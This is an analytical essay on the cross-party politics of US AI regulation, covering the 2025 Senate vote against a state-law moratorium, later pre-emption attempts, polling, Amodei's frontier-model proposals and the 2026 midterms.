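The average score of a small group can vary a lot by chance. Suppose a group has ten people, a common size for a focus group, and their scores at a given moment have a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin of error is then about 15 points for the group's average and about 22 for the difference between two such groups. A sentence that scores 60 with conservative men and 75 with liberal women may be equally popular with both. An average can also hide disagreement, since a score of 60 can come from ten lukewarm people or from five who love the sentence and five who dislike it.

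A dial measures how people feel about a sentence while they hear it, not whether the sentence changes what they want the government to do. The groups also all heard about present problems before future dangers, so the scores cannot show that the reverse order would have done worse.

Dial tests are much better at finding out which arguments fail and why, which helps in designing an experiment. Battiston and colleagues needed thousands of participants to measure an effect of 6.7 points. Detecting an effect of that size four times out of five would take about 800 people in each group. With 3,200 people, a researcher could randomly show some the executives' warnings, some the incident, some both and some neither, and see whether conservatives really react differently from liberals. With 6,400, she could also tell half of them which party supports the rules.

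## A cross-party alliance in practice: the fight over state AI laws

Most Republicans and most Democrats tell pollsters they want rules for AI. The dispute over state AI laws is the best test so far of whether their politicians can act together. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision. Supporters of overriding state AI laws have since tried several other routes, and the groups that defeated the provision have not always stayed on the same side.

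### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans put the moratorium in Trump's "big, beautiful" budget bill because the Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority. Every provision in such a bill has to affect federal money, so the Senate version, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, tied the moratorium to federal funding. States that enforced AI laws would have risked losing money for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) lists Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, among the measure's backers.

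Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, counts legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. They had different reasons. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, feared losing state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. Artists also had a stake, because a 2024 Tennessee law protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. The Markup (2025) reported that other Republican dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, defended state laws on robocalls and self-driving cars, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, attacked "Big Tech billionaires". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose main concern is catastrophic risk, objected to blocking state rules with no federal law in their place.

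These people could oppose the same provision without agreeing on how capable AI is or what states should do about it.

Cruz nearly broke the alliance before the vote. He offered Blackburn a five-year moratorium with exemptions for some state laws, and she accepted. Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Blackburn changed her mind within about a day and became a lead sponsor of the amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). (This EPIC is the Electronic Privacy Information Center, not the energy institute in Chicago.)

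The 99–1 result exaggerates how many senators opposed pre-emption, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once his deal had collapsed. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Republicans held 53 seats, so a united Democratic side needed only four Republican votes to win. The alliance's main achievement was finding those few Republicans and keeping their support.

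The vote left nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals pending, according to *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* in the libertarian magazine Reason.

### Later attempts at pre-emption

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, but failed. Trump then signed an executive order in December. Toscano and Stone report that it directed Sacks and the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, but told the advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. That exemption addressed one of Blackburn's main objections but did nothing for unions or consumer groups.

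An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has made that argument against every federal pre-emption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Blackburn also published a national AI bill. Its full name includes a promise to eliminate "regulatory interstate chaos", which suggests that she was open to national rules but objected to losing Tennessee's protections with nothing in return.

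In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different bargain. Their 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and in exchange OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

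Unlike the 2025 moratorium, which offered its opponents nothing, the June draft offered something to people who fear a catastrophe. Their allies, who care about consumers and workers, would have borne much of the loss. The draft did not win over the safety group that Roll Call quoted, perhaps because the audits looked weak. The freeze would also probably have covered state laws about catastrophic risk, such as the one California passed in 2025. A draft with stricter audits and a narrower freeze might do more to divide the alliance.

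Anthropic proposed a way to avoid that division in the same month. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the federal government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and should pre-empt state laws narrowly enough to leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. Congress has adopted neither plan.

### What voters think of pre-emption

Toscano and Stone's January 2026 survey is the most detailed on this subject. Its sponsor, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, opposes pre-emption. In polls in June and November 2025, the institute found that Americans opposed it too, by about three to one.

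In the January survey, 62% of voters agreed that state governments should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home. That figure alone does not show support in both parties. If half the voters lean Republican and everyone else agreed, only about a quarter of Republicans would have to agree to reach 62%. But Toscano and Stone report strong support for regulating AI on both sides, grouping people by their 2024 vote, or by ideology if they did not vote.

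The parties differed more over candidates. Democrats strongly opposed candidates who backed pre-emption. Republicans were roughly neutral nationally, but they opposed such candidates in Michigan and Louisiana and, in the candidate experiment, in the states where Trump did best. Republican members of Congress from those states are most at risk from a primary challenge on the issue.

The question's wording matters more than the sponsor's position. "Free to regulate" is an attractive phrase, and a question that contrasted one national standard with fifty different ones might have got a different answer. Toscano and Stone defend their neutrality by pointing out that several respondents accused the survey of favouring the AI industry. That is weak evidence, because people who write comments at the end of a survey tend to have the strongest feelings.

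### Two statements with signatures from left and right

Alliances on AI have also formed around public statements. In October 2025, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Other signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The preamble listed dangers from lost jobs and lost freedom to human extinction without ranking them, so people could sign for different reasons.

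The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 also attracted signatories from both left and right, but it makes many demands, covering human control, concentrated power, family and community, personal freedom, and companies' responsibility for harm. The demand from October 2025 is one of them.

*AI Principles* (2026), the polling behind the declaration, surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Respondents read pairs of short statements, one based on the declaration and one arguing for speed and lighter rules, and chose the one they agreed with more.

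| Subject of the pair | Declaration's side | Opposing side |
|---|---|---|
| Human control, with an off-switch | 77% | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 69% | 16% |
| Relationships and children | 73% | 15% |
| Freedom, data rights, no legal rights for AI | 73% | 13% |
| Companies' responsibility for harm | 72% | 15% |
| All five subjects together | 80% | 10% |

The poll's published totals are not broken down by party, but they can be used to calculate the minimum support among Trump's voters. About 47.5% of the sample had voted for Trump in 2024, so even if everyone else chose the declaration's side in the last pair, at least 58% of Trump's voters must have chosen it too for the total to reach 80%.

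These numbers probably still overstate agreement. Each statement combines several ideas, so someone who cares only about protecting children can't support that without accepting the rest. The opposing statements defend narrow liability and warn against "heavy rules", positions few voters would defend unprompted. The combined pair also came last, when people had already picked the declaration's side up to five times and may have wanted to be consistent.

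Support was lower for the most radical item, prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe. When asked about it directly, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. By the same arithmetic, as few as 35% of Trump's voters might have agreed. A long list of demands can therefore bring people into an alliance even if many of them don't support the most radical one.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

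On 30 November 2026 Amodei asked Congress for a law on the most advanced models. In a September essay he had called for slower development, and the heads of other leading companies had supported him. The companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were no new laws eleven weeks after the September essay.

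Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a complete pause. He thinks it infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states must not get ahead and the benefits of AI are large. His proposed law has five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the essay, describes in detail:

- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model, including those they use only internally.
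- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control. The government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do inside banks.
- A company would have to wait before using a new model to build the next one. VandeHei and Allen give the period as 60 to 90 days.
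- An agency would hold back models that reached set levels of ability without matching safeguards.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions address the objections that defeated the moratorium. The unions and consumer groups that rejected the June draft would keep the state laws they care about.

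David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that the plan was "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to protect itself from rivals. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of tests and evaluators, but that the plan does not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had made the same charge in August. The charge resembles the case that Andreessen and Thierer make against regulation in general.

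Sacks's point about small models is a strong objection to a law that covers every model. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, so a firm that adapts a small model for its accounts department should fall outside them. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. If Congress extended the law to cover those, it would impose the costs that Sacks describes.

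The proposals could also hurt Anthropic. Capability limits would affect the most capable models first, so the leading company would have to stop while its rivals caught up. The cost of tests and evaluators could instead help Anthropic, because it would most burden smaller companies trying to reach the frontier. Which effect is larger depends on where an agency sets the limits, so Anthropic would have a strong reason to lobby over them.

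Some critics on the left want regulation but distrust Amodei as much as Sacks does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed in September that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that the November proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

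People who disagree about AI executives' warnings thus share a distrust of the executives themselves. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI executives as a political liability. The conservatives in the dial tests were no more receptive to the executives' warnings. Amodei may have written the version of the law most acceptable to the alliance of 2025, but he is a poor choice to lead it.

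### What the 2026 midterms showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 3 November elections. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

Post-election polls disagree about how much AI influenced the vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters in exit polls called data centres a top issue. But Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that AI came last, at 1%, among the things that drove people's votes in a poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm.

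Both results can be right. A voter can have several top issues but only one that mattered most, and someone angry about a data centre near her home may be thinking about electricity bills rather than AI. Cygnal's respondents did name AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Voters supported action on AI, but it rarely decided their vote, which fits the low salience found in earlier polls.

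Opposition to data centres was clearest in local ballot measures. Mills reports that the side against development won 40 of 41. These votes were held in places where people already cared enough to put a measure on the ballot, so they do not represent the country. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own community.

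The industry's election spending achieved little. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. But Republicans lost in many places that year, so these defeats do not necessarily reflect voters' views on AI.

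The primaries provide evidence in the other direction. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that two rival AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had written a state AI bill. Bores lost but said that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue. Other candidates may still be wary of becoming targets.

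The elections may have made AI more of a party issue. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026). Climate Power, the climate campaign group that published the result, has reason to encourage Democrats to run on the subject. In AP-NORC's September poll, by contrast, the parties were almost level on AI. If the advantage is real, Democrats have an incentive to keep the issue for themselves, and Republicans who want rules will find it harder to say so.

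### Climate change as a warning

Climate change was not always a party issue in the United States. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. As with the 99–1 vote on the moratorium, senators who agreed on what to reject still disagreed about what to do instead. Oil, coal and car companies campaigned against the Kyoto treaty, and the public came to associate climate action with Al Gore, the Democratic vice-president. In the late 1990s Gallup found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that global warming had begun, but by 2008 they were more than 30 points apart. Only eight Republicans voted for the House bill to cap emissions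 in 2009. AI regulation now also has wealthy opponents, visible costs and one party that may gain from being identified with the issue. An important difference is that several of the companies Congress would regulate are asking for a law, although that has not yet won over many Republicans.

### A narrow agreement or one account of the danger

People who want an alliance on AI safety can ask each camp to support a policy for its own reasons, or they can try to persuade every camp to see the danger the same way. The first approach has the better record. It defeated the moratorium and put Bannon and Rice on the same list of signatories. Under this approach, a union official who thinks chatbots are overhyped doesn't have to accept that they might end humanity, and a religious conservative doesn't have to accept the union's view of employers.

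Opponents can weaken the alliance by offering concessions to one partner at a time. Cruz offered Blackburn exemptions, Trump's order spared child-safety laws, and the June draft included audits for people worried about catastrophe. Partners who have only a policy in common may have no reason to refuse the part of it they want. Agreeing in advance that any federal law must leave stricter state laws in place would make such offers harder, because each partner would keep its own protections whatever federal rules Congress chose.

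A narrow agreement also tends to settle on the measures that are easiest to support. Making companies liable for harm to children is popular in both parties, but it would not stop a company from training a dangerous model. The power to block a training run makes sense only to people who believe a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. That is the best argument for trying to spread one account of the danger. People who shared it would have their own reason to reject a bad bargain, and they might support measures that no other interest would lead them to support.

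There is little evidence that campaigners can do this across all camps. The speeches that Battiston and colleagues tested had no detectable lasting effect, and even voters who expect extinction rarely make AI a priority. The camps' accounts also conflict. Doctorow regards talk of catastrophe as good for sales, so he would have to abandon part of his own case to adopt it. If one party's leaders adopted a single account, cue-taking could turn the other party's supporters against it.

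A real incident would probably persuade more people than a campaign, although the dial tests are only weak evidence for this. Compulsory incident reporting is therefore a useful demand for a narrow alliance. Child-safety groups would learn which products had harmed children, unions would learn about failures at work, and safety researchers would learn when a model had escaped control. If the dangers are real, the reports would also give the camps shared evidence without requiring them to agree beforehand on what it would show.

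Some of the reasons for the alliance depend on who governs. States' rights appeal to Democrats while Trump controls the executive branch, but a future Democratic president might prefer a national law that overrides Republican states. Republicans and Democrats swapped places on confidence in federal regulation of AI when the White House changed hands. Concern for children, musicians' voices and jobs depends less on who is president, so an alliance built on it would be more likely to survive an election.

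The alliance's next test begins in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Parekh expects Senate Democrats to introduce a comprehensive AI bill. It would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, and neither is likely without Republican senators like those who turned against the moratorium in 2025. A bill designed mainly to embarrass Republicans over data centres would lose those senators' support. A bill that kept state laws and added incident reports and tests would give Blackburn, the unions and the safety groups something each had asked for, and Republicans in strongly pro-Trump states would have some cover from their own voters.
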